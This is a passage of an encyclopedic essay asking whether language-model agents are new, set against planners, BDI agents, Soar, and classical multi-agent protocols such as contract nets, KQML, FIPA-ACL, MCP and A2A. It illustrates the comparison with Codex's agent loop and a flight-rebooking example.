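# Are planning, goal-directed AI agents a new step beyond earlier agent architectures?

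## What an agent is, and four ways in which one could be new

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly perceives its surroundings and acts on them to meet a goal. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1970s, first as planning programs and later as mobile robots and groups of programs that negotiate with one another. Since 2023, developers have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose an agent's actions, and the resulting systems have spread under the name "agentic AI". Some researchers hold that these systems are a new kind of machine, and perhaps a separate route to general intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals across many tasks and surroundings, including unfamiliar ones. Others hold that they mostly recombine designs from decades of agent research. The disagreement is partly about facts, but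 a good part of it is about words, because the people involved use "agent", "agentic" and "new" in more than one sense.

### The definition and the older families

In their survey *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed four properties that make a computer system an agent. Autonomy means operating without direct human intervention and having some control over its own actions and internal state. Social ability means exchanging messages with other agents, and possibly with people. Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding in good time to changes in it. Proactiveness means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal, rather than only responding. A thermostat meets the one-line definition above because it reads a temperature and switches the heating, but it fails this longer list because it doesn't take the initiative or exchange messages.

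In a later text, Jennings and Wooldridge defined an agent more briefly as a computer system situated in some environment and capable of acting there autonomously "in order to meet its design objectives". Under this definition, an agent's goals can come entirely from its designer, and it needs no wishes of its own.

Wooldridge and Jennings called their four properties the weak notion of agency. The strong notion, common among AI researchers, adds that people describe or build the system in mental terms such as belief and intention. These terms can fit even very simple devices. In an example Wooldridge and Jennings took from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, a light switch can be coherently described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is useless because we already have a simpler mechanical account of the switch. Mental terms are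 useful only when the mechanical account is missing or too unwieldy to use, and we learn little about a machine from the fact that they fit it. Wooldridge and Jennings also worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term if nobody discussed its meaning.

The older families of agent differ mainly in how they choose the next action. Symbolic planners work it out in advance. STRIPS, a planner from 1971, took a description of the world, a goal state and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, then searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. It performed poorly on even moderately complex problems, and theoretical results from the 1980s suggested that even much better planners would be too slow for any system under time pressure. Reactive robots, which Rodney Brooks of MIT championed in that decade, have no plan and no central model of the world. They run on layers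 of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, that compete for control of the robot. Hybrid agents combine a fast reactive layer with a slower planning layer.

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data and chooses what to do from a library of plans written by programmers. The best-known early example, the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987, was used on simulated maintenance procedures for the space shuttle. Reinforcement-learning agents get their behaviour from training instead. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, describes such an agent as a function that repeatedly takes an observation and returns an action; training adjusts the function so that its actions earn more reward. Classical multi-agent systems consist of several interacting agents built by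 the methods of the 1980s to 2010s, without language models. Their designers put much of their effort into communication and agreement. An international foundation began issuing standards for messages between agents in 1996, as Botti recounts in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), and researchers worked out procedures for auctions, negotiation and trust.

### How a language model becomes an agent

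A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. Software converts the input text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces more tokens one at a time until its response is complete. On its own, the model is not an agent, because it answers once, keeps no record of the exchange, and cannot act on anything outside the text.

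The missing parts come from the harness, an ordinary program around the model that supplies tools and memory, passes messages and runs the agent loop. On each pass through the loop, the model reads the history so far, picks an action and receives the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a change from a "stateless text-completion engine" to a stateful, goal-directed agent.

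Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a first-hand account of how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces a piece of software to its readers. The harness adds standing instructions, a note on which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder, and a list of tools for running commands on the computer, searching the web, and writing and updating a task plan. It sends all of this to the model as one long text. The model responds with a request to run the command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the text and sends it all back. The model's next output may be a command that edits the file, which the harness also runs before appending the result. The cycle ends when the model produces an ordinary message to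 the user, such as "I added a diagram", and no further request.

The loop's memory is the growing text. Codex sends the full history with every request, and a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the text may outgrow the context window, the maximum amount that the model can handle at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter record and continues. The harness keeps this record between separate calls to the model, which makes a long series of calls look from outside like one steady pursuit of a goal.

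Opinions differ on how much of this apparatus is essential. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) argues that four parts are necessary: the loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters the context window, and at least one control (such as a limit or an independent check) that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Without the loop, the system "answers once and stops". De Macedo treats multiple agents and further training of the model as optional. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses the word "agent" much more loosely, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. A chatbot's single reply would then qualify, although it lacks the repeated action that Wooldridge and Jennings had in mind. The narrower sense is the useful one for comparing old agents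 with new, so "language-model agent" here means an agent in which a large language model chooses the next action.

Codex fits the 1995 list fairly well. It works without intervention between the request and the final message, responds to each result, and exchanges messages with its user. Whether it is proactive is more debatable, because it chooses its own intermediate steps but starts only when somebody types a request.

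An agent's good test score does not show whether the model or the harness was responsible for it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes the generative model as supplying the "policy", which is how to reason and what action to propose, and the architecture around it as supplying the "machinery" that checks, carries out and records those proposals. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together.

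### Two meanings of "agentic AI"

No definition of "agentic AI" is generally accepted. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the research lab of the French data protection authority, cites an OECD report from February 2026 that collected around ten definitions. One difference among them matters most for judging whether these agents are new.

Used broadly, the term covers any language-model system that pursues a goal with some autonomy. Nowaczyk, for example, defines agentic systems as goal-directed decision-makers that use tools and operate in closed loops, where each action's result feeds into the next decision. A single model in one harness qualifies. Botti finds much the same meaning in a good deal of industry writing and objects that it describes only what was already called an intelligent agent in the 1990s.

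In its narrow use, "agentic AI" refers only to coordinated teams of agents. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, define an "AI agent" as a single system that uses tools to complete a well-defined task, such as sorting email or answering customers. They define "agentic AI" as several specialised agents that communicate and divide a larger job among themselves, such as a group of research assistants or a fleet of robots. They regard the move from AI agents to agentic AI as a paradigm shift. Other writers have adopted these terms, and *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, draws the same distinction.

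Codex working on the README is therefore agentic AI by Nowaczyk's definition but not by that of Sapkota and colleagues. To show that agentic AI is new in the broad sense, one has to show how language-model agents differ from earlier planners, robots and BDI agents, whereas in the narrow sense the claim is about teams of agents and the comparison is with classical multi-agent systems. An impressive result from one model in a loop supports only the broad claim. Using "language-model agent" for a single system and "agent team" for several working on one task avoids the ambiguity.

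### Four senses of "new"

People who ask whether today's agents are new may be asking whether the idea behind them is new (concept), whether they work in a new way (mechanism), whether they can do things that earlier agents could not (capability), or whether they lead to general intelligence by a path of their own (route). The answers can differ for the same machine, and the jet engine is a well-documented example.

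In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) argues that every technology serves a purpose through a base principle, the idea of putting some effect to use. A clock, for instance, counts the beats of something that oscillates at a steady rate. Arthur calls a technology radically novel when it serves its purpose through a principle not used for that purpose before, so new parts alone are not enough. By this test, the separate condenser James Watt added to Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was an improvement rather than an invention, although Arthur adds that improvements sometimes matter more to the economy than inventions do.

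In the 1920s aircraft designers wanted planes to fly faster in the thin air at high altitude, where piston engines ran short of oxygen and propellers had less to push against. In 1929 the British engineer Frank Whittle considered several alternatives, including rockets and a fan driven by a piston engine, before he thought of driving the compressor with a turbine. The concept was not new. John Barber had patented a gas turbine in 1791, and Maxime Guillaume had filed a patent for a turbojet aircraft engine in 1921, but nobody built Guillaume's engine because compressors were not yet good enough. Arthur thinks inventors always borrow their principles from something that already exists.

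The turbojet's mechanism, however, was new to powered flight. A piston engine turns a propeller that pushes air back. A turbojet compresses a steady stream of air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas, which also spins the turbine that drives the compressor. The capability was also new, since jets could fly at speeds where propellers lose efficiency, but early jets burned more fuel, and propellers still serve small aircraft well. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US National Bureau of Standards saw no prospect of practical value in jet propulsion, but he was judging it at the low altitudes and speeds of his time. A jet aircraft flew in 1939. Whether one machine counts as more capable than another depends a good deal on the task used to compare them.

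As for route, the jet engine did not lead to the more distant goal of spaceflight, because it needs air to burn its fuel. Rockets, an older technology, made spaceflight possible.

A system can also use a new mechanism without being more capable. The Italian engineer Secondo Campini built a jet in which an ordinary piston engine drove the compressor, and one version was slower than the same design with a propeller.

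Each of the four questions needs its own kind of evidence. Earlier publications can show whether the concept is new. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their 1995 survey with an imagined assistant that notices an email accepting its owner's conference paper and, without being asked, consults databases and presents the cheapest travel options. They did not expect such a system soon, but they had described the idea in print, so anyone who calls it new today has to name some part of it that their description lacked.

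Mechanism is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whether one looks at the whole agent or at its parts. Arthur points out that technologies consist of parts that are themselves technologies, each with its own principle. As a whole, a language-model agent perceives, chooses and acts in a loop, as agents did decades ago. But it chooses with a trained network, whereas a BDI agent used a plan library. Arthur's criterion does not settle whether an agent's base principle is the loop or the means of choosing, and he allows that the newness of a principle is often open to debate.

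Whether an agent is new in capability has to be tested on tasks that earlier agents failed. An agent can be new in this sense even if the concept behind it is old. Botti denies that agentic AI introduces any new idea, but he describes a language model's ability to take an arbitrary instruction and break it into steps as "a leap in capability" over an agent confined to a fixed library of plans.

The claim about route, that agents offer their own path to general intelligence, is the most ambitious of the four, and success on any particular task cannot establish it. The usual alternative is a single large model, one trained network expected to handle all tasks itself, which critics call "monolithic". To establish the claim, one would need evidence that the arrangement of agents adds something a better single model would not have provided anyway. If a team of agents improves only when somebody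 installs a stronger model in each harness, the progress towards general intelligence comes from the model, even if the team is new in other ways.

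## How today's single agents resemble older designs

Botti, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, makes the fullest case that a language-model agent is an old design with a new component. Botti regards the name "agentic AI" as a rebranding, and also compares the parts of these agents with earlier designs. Deciding when to use a search engine or a calculator is like choosing an effector, any part through which an agent acts on its surroundings, such as a robot's gripper. ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, resembles older planning systems that had internal as well as external actions. The common arrangement in which a "planner" passes steps to "executors" resembles hierarchical task planning.

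Botti is partly concerned that developers who think their work is unprecedented will not read the older literature, and may repeat its mistakes or solve problems that already have solutions. That is a good reason to read it even if the resemblance is loose. Whether today's agents are new depends on how close the resemblance is, which varies a good deal from one part of an agent to another.

### Planning before acting

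Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner they were still programming for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that had to find its way around and push objects from place to place. The planner's world model was a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is at *a*" and "box B is at *c*". For each action the robot could take, the planner had an operator with a name, the preconditions that must hold before the action, and the action's effects, listed as statements to add to the world model and statements to delete. To push a box from *c* to *b*, for example, both the box and the robot must be at *c*. Afterwards the planner deletes those two statements and adds that both are at *b*.

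The planner assumed that anything on neither list stayed the same. This avoided the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged. Each time the robot moved, an earlier system by Cordell Green might have to prove that a box the robot had not touched was still in the same place. Such proofs used up much of the effort that should have gone into finding a plan.

The goal was also a logical statement, such as "some box is at *b*". Nilsson and Fikes's planner looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, then for an operator that would reduce it. This avoided trying every possible action from every state, which would soon have produced an unmanageable number of states. If the operator's preconditions did not hold, the planner treated meeting them as a smaller problem and solved it the same way. Pushing could put a box at *b*, but the robot first had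 to be next to the box, so the planner looked for an operator that would move the robot there. The finished plan was to go to *c* and then push the box to *b*. The planner applied operators only to its world model, so the robot stayed still during the search. Separate routines moved the robot once there was a plan.

Hierarchical task planning begins with a task instead of a description of the desired state. Programmers supply methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only directly executable actions are left. "Travel to Lisbon" might become booking a seat, getting to the airport and flying, and "booking a seat" might become choosing a flight and paying for it. If the first method fails, the planner can try a second one if it exists, such as going by rail. Botti's comparison with planner and executor agents holds for the division of labour, since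 in both cases one component breaks up the task before others carry out the pieces. It doesn't hold for the methods, because a language model can usually break up a task for which no programmer has written one.

### The BDI cycle

The BDI agent was one response to the slowness of symbolic planners. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* traces the design to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human planning and to the Procedural Reasoning System, both from 1987. Bratman treated an intention as a partial plan that a person is committed to carrying out. Someone who intends to fly to Lisbon tomorrow has already decided to go and can turn to working out how to get to the airport.

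A BDI agent repeats a short cycle. It takes in new information and revises its beliefs. It then uses these beliefs and its current intentions to generate options, which are things it could now try to bring about. A filter picks the options the agent will commit to, which become intentions. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes the filter as a check on whether a desire is realistic and achievable, given the agent's beliefs. The agent then carries out a step of an intention and looks for new information. It drops an intention when it has achieved the goal or believes the goal is impossible. Botti adds a third reason for dropping an intention, the arrival of a higher-priority goal.

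Researchers have disagreed about how firmly such an agent should hold to its goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe two kinds of commitment from earlier work by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. A "fanatically committed" agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal under other conditions its designer has specified. If somebody calls off the meeting in Lisbon, the fanatically committed agent still sends the traveller there. Nowaczyk explains that designers want commitment because an agent that replans after every small disturbance is unpredictable and wastes effort switching between plans. But an agent that seldom reconsiders can keep following a plan that no longer makes sense.

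Working BDI agents did not always follow the theory. Rao and Georgeff observed in *BDI Agents* (1995) that formal theories and programs had developed "with little or no connection". Some BDI programming languages also let an agent abandon an intention sooner than the standard commitment rule permits. Language-model agents therefore cannot be excluded from the BDI family just because they fit the textbook cycle loosely.

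### One cancelled flight in both designs

Suppose an airline cancels an evening flight, and a passenger must reach Lisbon by 9 a.m. the next day for under 400 euros. A travel company's BDI agent has a stored plan for this called "rebook". As is usual in a plan library, the plan specifies a triggering event, a condition, and a series of steps. The event is a cancellation. The condition is that another flight has a free seat and meets the deadline and the budget. The steps are to reserve the seat, pay, and send the ticket to the passenger.

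When the cancellation notice arrives, the agent deletes its belief that the traveller has a seat. It consults the airline's database and adds three beliefs: one flight lands at 11 p.m. and costs 310 euros, another lands at 7:40 a.m. and costs 380, and a third lands at 10:15 a.m. and costs 120. The first two meet the plan's condition, so they become options. The filter selects the cheaper one, and the agent forms an intention to book the 11 p.m. flight. The reservation fails because someone else has just taken the last seat. The agent revises its beliefs, drops the intention as impossible, and on the next pass adopts the 7:40 flight, which it books successfully. The desire to get the traveller to Lisbon persists throughout, and if the airline cancels the 7:40 flight as well, that event will trigger the same plan again.

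A language-model agent starts with the traveller's message explaining the problem, the deadline and the budget. The harness combines this with descriptions of its tools for searching for flights, booking them and sending messages. The model writes a short to-do list (find flights, check times and prices, book, confirm) and requests a search. The harness runs the search and appends the same three flights to the history. The model requests a booking on the 11 p.m. flight, and the harness appends an error message that the flight is full. On its next pass, the model reads the whole history, including the error, and requests the 7:40 flight. The booking goes through, and the agent sends the traveller a confirmation.

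The two agents end up booking the same seat after the same setback. Nowaczyk matches beliefs with an agent's memory and its picture of the world, desires with goals and constraints, and intentions with active plans and queued tool calls. With Botti's comparison of tools and effectors, the line-up looks like this:

| Job | BDI agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the situation | Beliefs, stored as data | Text in the context window, plus any saved notes |
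| Holding the goal | Desires | The traveller's request, with its deadline and budget |
| Committing to a course of action | Intention to book a particular flight | To-do list and pending tool calls |
| Finding the steps | Plan library | Plan that the model generates for the occasion |
| Acting | Effectors | Tools |
| Giving up on a course of action | Rules in the BDI program | The model's response to the history, plus any limits in the harness |

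Tools and effectors correspond most closely, since ordinary code makes the booking in both designs and could even be the same code. Context is a looser match for beliefs. The BDI agent deletes its belief that the 11 p.m. flight has a free seat, but the language-model agent's history keeps both the search result that listed the flight as available and the later error message that contradicts it. The model has to infer each time which of the two is current.

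The weakest match is between an intention and a to-do list. The program that runs a BDI agent's cycle keeps an intention in force until a condition for dropping it is met. A language-model agent's to-do list is more text for the model to read, so writing an item down does not guarantee that the model will get to it. Nowaczyk proposes putting the commitment into the harness, where one check decides whether a proposed plan becomes an intention, and others drop the intention if new evidence arrives, a precondition fails or the risk grows too large. With these checks, an agent is committed in much the way that a BDI agent is, unlike a bare model in a loop, so the resemblance depends partly on how the developer builds the harness.

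Some systems fall between the two designs. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which keeps the BDI cycle but stores beliefs as ordinary sentences instead of logical symbols. Each stored plan has a condition, also written as a sentence, and a language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another decides whether the agent's beliefs satisfy it. In the Lisbon case, such an agent could hold the belief "a later flight still has seats" and match it to a plan for use when "the traveller can still fly tonight", even though the wording differs. This design suggests that developers can replace the parts of a BDI agent one at a time.

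### Soar and the CoALA framework

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares today's agents with cognitive architectures, which are programs that combine perception, memory, decision-making and learning in a single design based on theories of the human mind. Researchers have built hundreds of them, and the paper's main example is Soar, from the 1980s. The paper's framework, CoALA, describes language-model agents in the same vocabulary.

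Soar runs on productions, which are rules that pair a condition with an action. In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon illustrated the idea with a thermostat made of four rules. It stops if the temperature is between 70 and 72 degrees Fahrenheit. If the temperature is below 32, it calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater. It turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 and the furnace is off, and turns it off if the temperature is above 72 and the furnace is on. Soar keeps its rules in procedural memory. It also has a working memory for current perceptions, goals and intermediate results, a semantic memory for facts about the world, and an episodic memory for a record of the agent's past behaviour.

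On each cycle, Soar checks its rules against working memory. Some of the matching rules propose actions and others rank them, and Soar then selects the best action and applies it. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes three ways this can fail: no rule proposes an action, Soar has too little knowledge to choose between proposals, or it lacks the knowledge to apply the action it has chosen. Each of these failures is called an impasse. Soar responds by opening a substate, where it runs the same cycle to resolve the impasse. It can also learn, either by giving more weight to rules that have led to good results or by adding new rules to its procedural memory.

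Productions are linked to language models because they began as a way of rewriting strings of symbols. In the 1940s the logician Emil Post used such rules to study what logical systems can derive. Completing a text can be described in the same way. If X is the prompt and Y a continuation, the model in effect applies a rule that turns X into XY. The model assigns each possible continuation a probability, P(Y | X), and the software draws one according to these probabilities. Sumers and colleagues therefore call a language model a probabilistic production system. They acknowledge a clear limit to the analogy. A person can read Newell and Simon's four rules, but a language model's "rules" are implicit in billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

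In CoALA, a language-model agent has the same four kinds of memory as Soar. The agent's procedural memory consists of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the harness code. External actions affect the outside world. Internal actions retrieve something from long-term memory, reason about what is in working memory, or learn by writing to long-term memory. On each cycle the agent proposes actions, may evaluate and select among them, and then carries one out. In the Lisbon example, the list of flights is in working memory, writing the to-do list is a reasoning action, and booking a seat is an external action.

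Sumers and colleagues applied this scheme to several agents prominent at the time and showed how they differed. SayCan, a kitchen robot, had a fixed set of 551 skills, such as finding an apple or going to the table. It scored every skill for usefulness and feasibility, and it had no internal actions. ReAct added reasoning but proposed one action at a time, without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, a system for puzzles and writing tasks, did compare alternatives. It used the model to propose and score partial solutions, and a classical search algorithm to decide which to pursue and when to go back.

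The closest parallel with older designs is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager writes a small program for each new task, runs it, and revises it if it fails. If the program works, Voyager adds it to a library of skills that later programs can call. Its program for fighting a zombie, for instance, can call the one for making a stone sword. Voyager thus writes its own plan library, much as Soar can add rules to its own procedural memory. Voyager did worse in tests without the library.

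CoALA's designers fitted the framework to existing agents, so the good fit is not very surprising. The comparison with Soar is more impressive because it also showed what those agents lacked. In 2023 most language-model agents generated a single action and carried it out, and Sumers and colleagues identified evaluation and selection as the obvious next things to add. They knew of no agent that learned new ways of making decisions. A later position paper, *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026), points to many successful agents whose designs already follow older cognitive models or algorithms. That is good evidence that the older ideas are useful, though engineers can borrow a useful idea for a machine that works quite differently.

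Some of Soar's mechanisms have no counterpart in CoALA. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA does not require chunking, Soar's mechanism for turning the solution of an impasse into a new rule. CoALA also lacks the activation formulas of ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, which determine how easily the system recalls a piece of knowledge. Sumers and colleagues find it hard to separate memory from environment. CoALA allows an agent's Wikipedia lookup to be described either as consulting its own semantic memory or as acting on an outside source.

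### How much the resemblance proves

Botti's most general diagram of an agent shows a box with a question mark between sensors and actuators. The box stands for whatever technique chooses the actions, and Botti's examples include both planning and language models. Botti uses a thermostat as one example of an agent that perceives, decides and acts in a cycle. In a later paper, Botti argues that agents with language models keep this structure. Botti cites this as support for the "conceptual invariance" of the autonomous agent and calls agentic AI a "technological reconfiguration" of established ideas.

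This is convincing as a claim about the concept. But a diagram that leaves the deciding part blank applies however that part works, and one that fits even a thermostat excludes very little. It cannot settle whether today's agents have a new mechanism or new capabilities, because both depend on how that part works. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) goes further and criticizes the concept itself as persistently ambiguous and too closely modelled on human beings.

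BDI agents are a more demanding comparison than a thermostat, which has no options to filter and no commitments to drop. An agent that does these things shares more than a loop with the older designs. Abou Ali and Dornaika (2025), in a survey also titled *Agentic AI*, object to this comparison as "conceptual retrofitting". They argue that it creates a "false sense of continuity" between symbolic agents, which run planning algorithms on explicit data, and neural ones, which generate their next step probabilistically from a prompt. They point out that popular toolkits for building language-model agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen, do not implement a BDI architecture, even if people describe the results in BDI terms.

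Abou Ali and Dornaika are right that calling a line in a to-do list an "intention" does not give an agent the commitment rules of a BDI program. Their stronger claim, that the two mechanisms are fundamentally incompatible, is harder to accept, because NatBDI runs language models inside a BDI cycle and they want future systems to combine the two approaches. Their division between symbolic and neural systems is also not very clear. They place Markov decision processes, a mathematical framework for choosing actions step by step, on the symbolic side, but the same framework underlies the reinforcement learning they place on the neural side.

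Botti thinks language models have changed agents in important ways. They bring a "leap in capability" over a fixed library of plans, and they act as a universal interface between goals in ordinary language and formal actions, which was not reliably possible before deep learning. Botti therefore considers the excitement justified and advises agent researchers to use language models in their own designs, for example as the planner in a BDI agent. Sumers and colleagues reach a similar view from Soar's history. Language models ease two restrictions that were part of the reason cognitive architectures lost popularity: they needed many hand-written rules, and they worked only where logical statements could describe the situation.

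A fixed plan library is a rather weak standard of comparison, however, because older systems could also compose new plans. STRIPS was doing so in the early 1970s, and the survey *Planning in BDI agents* covers ways of building planning algorithms into BDI agents that do not depend on language models. But these planners could combine only actions whose preconditions and effects somebody had written out in a formal language. For the Lisbon trip, a programmer would have had to define what it means to hold a ticket, what booking one changes, and how a cancellation affects the rest of the journey. The language-model agent needs only a short description of each tool in ordinary language, because the model has learned from its training text what tickets and cancellations are. It may still find a way to Lisbon when no stored plan fits.

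## How today's agent teams compare with older multi-agent systems

Any team of agents needs a way to assign jobs, store shared results, and interpret messages. Designers of classical multi-agent systems had methods for all three by the mid-1990s. Today's teams still use some of these methods but not others.

### Contract nets and orchestrators

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) treated dividing up work as a negotiation between computers in a network, none of which had enough information to solve the whole problem. The computer, or node, that hands out a task is its manager, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Any node can take either role, and a contractor can also become a manager by splitting its task and contracting out the pieces.

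Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts an announcement that describes the task and gives node 25's position and a deadline for bids. Only nodes in area A with sensors may bid, and they must list their position and the name and type of each sensor. Node 42 qualifies. It ranks the announcements it has received by its distance from each manager, the node offering the task, because distance can cause communication problems. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it bids to that manager, node 25, listing two sensors of type S and one of type T. Node 25 selects contractors that are spread across its area and have a suitable variety of sensors. It awards node 42 a contract to supply data from the two S sensors, and node 42 reports the results.

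Node 42 chose by distance and node 25 by coverage, with no central controller. If node 42 breaks down, node 25 can announce the task again. A new node can join by listening for announcements and bidding. Bids are binding, so a node that wins several contracts at once has to queue them.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) later standardized a slightly modified version of the contract net protocol. Its *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification* (FIPA, 2002) added explicit messages for rejecting a bid. Once the manager accepts a bid, the bidder is committed to performing the task and must report completion or failure.

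In today's agent teams, an orchestrator divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results, as a manager did in the contract net. But the agents usually do not bid for the work. The orchestrator typically picks an agent and sends it instructions. This is closer to what Smith called a directed contract, in which a manager that already knows a suitable node skips the announcement and sends the award directly. The node could still refuse a directed contract and give its reasons. In many agent teams, a worker agent has no step for refusing and starts when the harness sends it a prompt.

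Developers can add bidding back to agent teams. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a contract net for language-model agents, in which each bid gives an expected completion time, a confidence level and the resources needed. These bids are hard to compare. *COALESCE* (2025) points out that a language model's skills are often qualitative and its results uncertain. An agent's stated confidence that it can review a legal document is much harder to check than whether node 42 has two S sensors. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) criticizes existing protocols for not separating the abilities an agent claims from those someone else has confirmed.

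*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) extends the old idea by limiting how many resources an agent may use and how long it may run. Smith's nodes had deadlines for bids, but a language-model agent can run up a large bill after it wins a job. Under the new contracts, an agent that delegates work must fit its contractors' budgets within its own. In the paper's experiments, these contracts cut token use in repetitive workflows by 90 percent.

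### Blackboards, shared files and MCP

Agents can also cooperate without sending each other messages. In a blackboard system, specialist programs read and write partial results in a shared store, called the blackboard. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, is the classic example. One program might post a guess at a syllable, and another might combine syllables into a guess at a word. A change on the blackboard made certain programs eligible to run, and a scheduler chose among them.

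Later researchers developed the shared store into "artifacts", which *Contemporary Agent Technology* describes as lasting objects with fixed operations and observable properties. A shared document, for instance, might let an agent write a passage or lock a section, and show every other agent which sections are locked. The document's program handles simultaneous edits, so the agents don't need their own rules for them.

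Many agent teams keep their work in shared files or a database and cooperate indirectly through it, as agents in some older multi-agent systems did. One agent saves a draft, and another finds it and revises it. But an ordinary folder has no scheduler to decide which agent should respond to a new entry, and it may not stop two agents from overwriting each other's work. A database can prevent overwriting, but developers usually have to write the scheduling into the harness.

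The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardizes how agents connect to tools. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent a list of tools with descriptions, runs the tool the agent requests and returns the result. Like the artifact model, MCP separates agents from their surroundings and gives them a standard way to act, but *Contemporary Agent Technology* warns against treating the two as equivalent. Artifacts have a lasting state that several agents can watch, which makes them useful for coordination, whereas a tool is usually just something an agent can call.

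### Speech acts and A2A

Classical agents also had to make the purpose of a message clear. The philosopher J. L. Austin had observed that people do things by speaking, such as promising or warning, and that the words alone may not show which act the speaker intends. "The window is open" could be a statement of fact, a request to close it or a warning about the cold. Designers of agent languages removed this ambiguity by labelling every message with the act it performs.

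*KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) calls this label a performative. In one example, an agent sends a stock server a message labelled "ask-one" to ask for the price of IBM shares. Other fields name the language of the question and the ontology, a shared vocabulary that fixes what terms such as "price" mean. The agent can use the label "ask-all" to request every matching answer instead of one. An agent that doesn't know whom to ask can turn to a facilitator, an agent that keeps track of the others and passes requests along. *The KQML Language* describes an "advertise" message that an agent uses to announce the kinds of request it will handle.

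FIPA's agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, defined its labels more strictly. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) gives the example of agent *i* asking agent *j* to deliver a box. Agent *j* replies with a message labelled "agree". Its fields identify the sender and receiver, the request it answers, the action (delivering box 17 to a certain location) and any qualification, in this case that the order has low priority. The standard defines "agree" as informing the receiver of an intention, written

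*I*ⱼ Done(⟨*j*, *act*⟩, *φ*),

which means that *j* intends to have done the action, subject to the condition *φ*. Agent *j* may send the message only if it believes that it has this intention and does not believe that *i* already has a view on the matter. The intended effect is that *i* comes to believe it too.

The message therefore commits *j* to an intention but does not guarantee that the box will arrive. Critics of the standard also objected that nobody could verify compliance, since other agents cannot inspect *j*'s intentions. The contract net standard avoids part of this difficulty because it also specifies what a successful bidder must do next.

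Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is an open protocol for communication between agents from different companies. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills, much as a KQML agent advertised the requests it could handle, and A2A messages track the progress of a task. A2A thus keeps the older approach to finding other agents and passing them work, but not the catalogue of speech acts with defined meanings. Agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language, so the receiving model has to infer whether a message is a question, an order or a warning.

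Language-model agents can deal with unfamiliar wording and ask for clarification, whereas FIPA's agents needed a shared ontology before they could exchange a useful message. The disadvantage is that an ordinary sentence can leave it unclear what is being requested. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor to the university and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already has the information, and should not contact the visitor and explain who wants to know. A classical agent language has different message types for asking what an agent already knows and asking it to find out, but an agent that receives an ordinary sentence might mistake the first request for the second.

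Developers can add some of the formality back to A2A. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes an A2A extension with rules for auctions and bargaining. In the auction, each bidder first submits a coded commitment to its bid and reveals the amount later, so it cannot change the bid after committing. The bargaining rules determine which moves are legal, but each agent decides how much to concede.

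### Four properties that agent teams may lack

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, criticizes today's teams much more sharply. It argues that many have taken the name "multi-agent system" without the characteristics that went with it. Michael Wooldridge, whose 1995 survey with Jennings supplied the four properties of an agent, co-wrote the paper.

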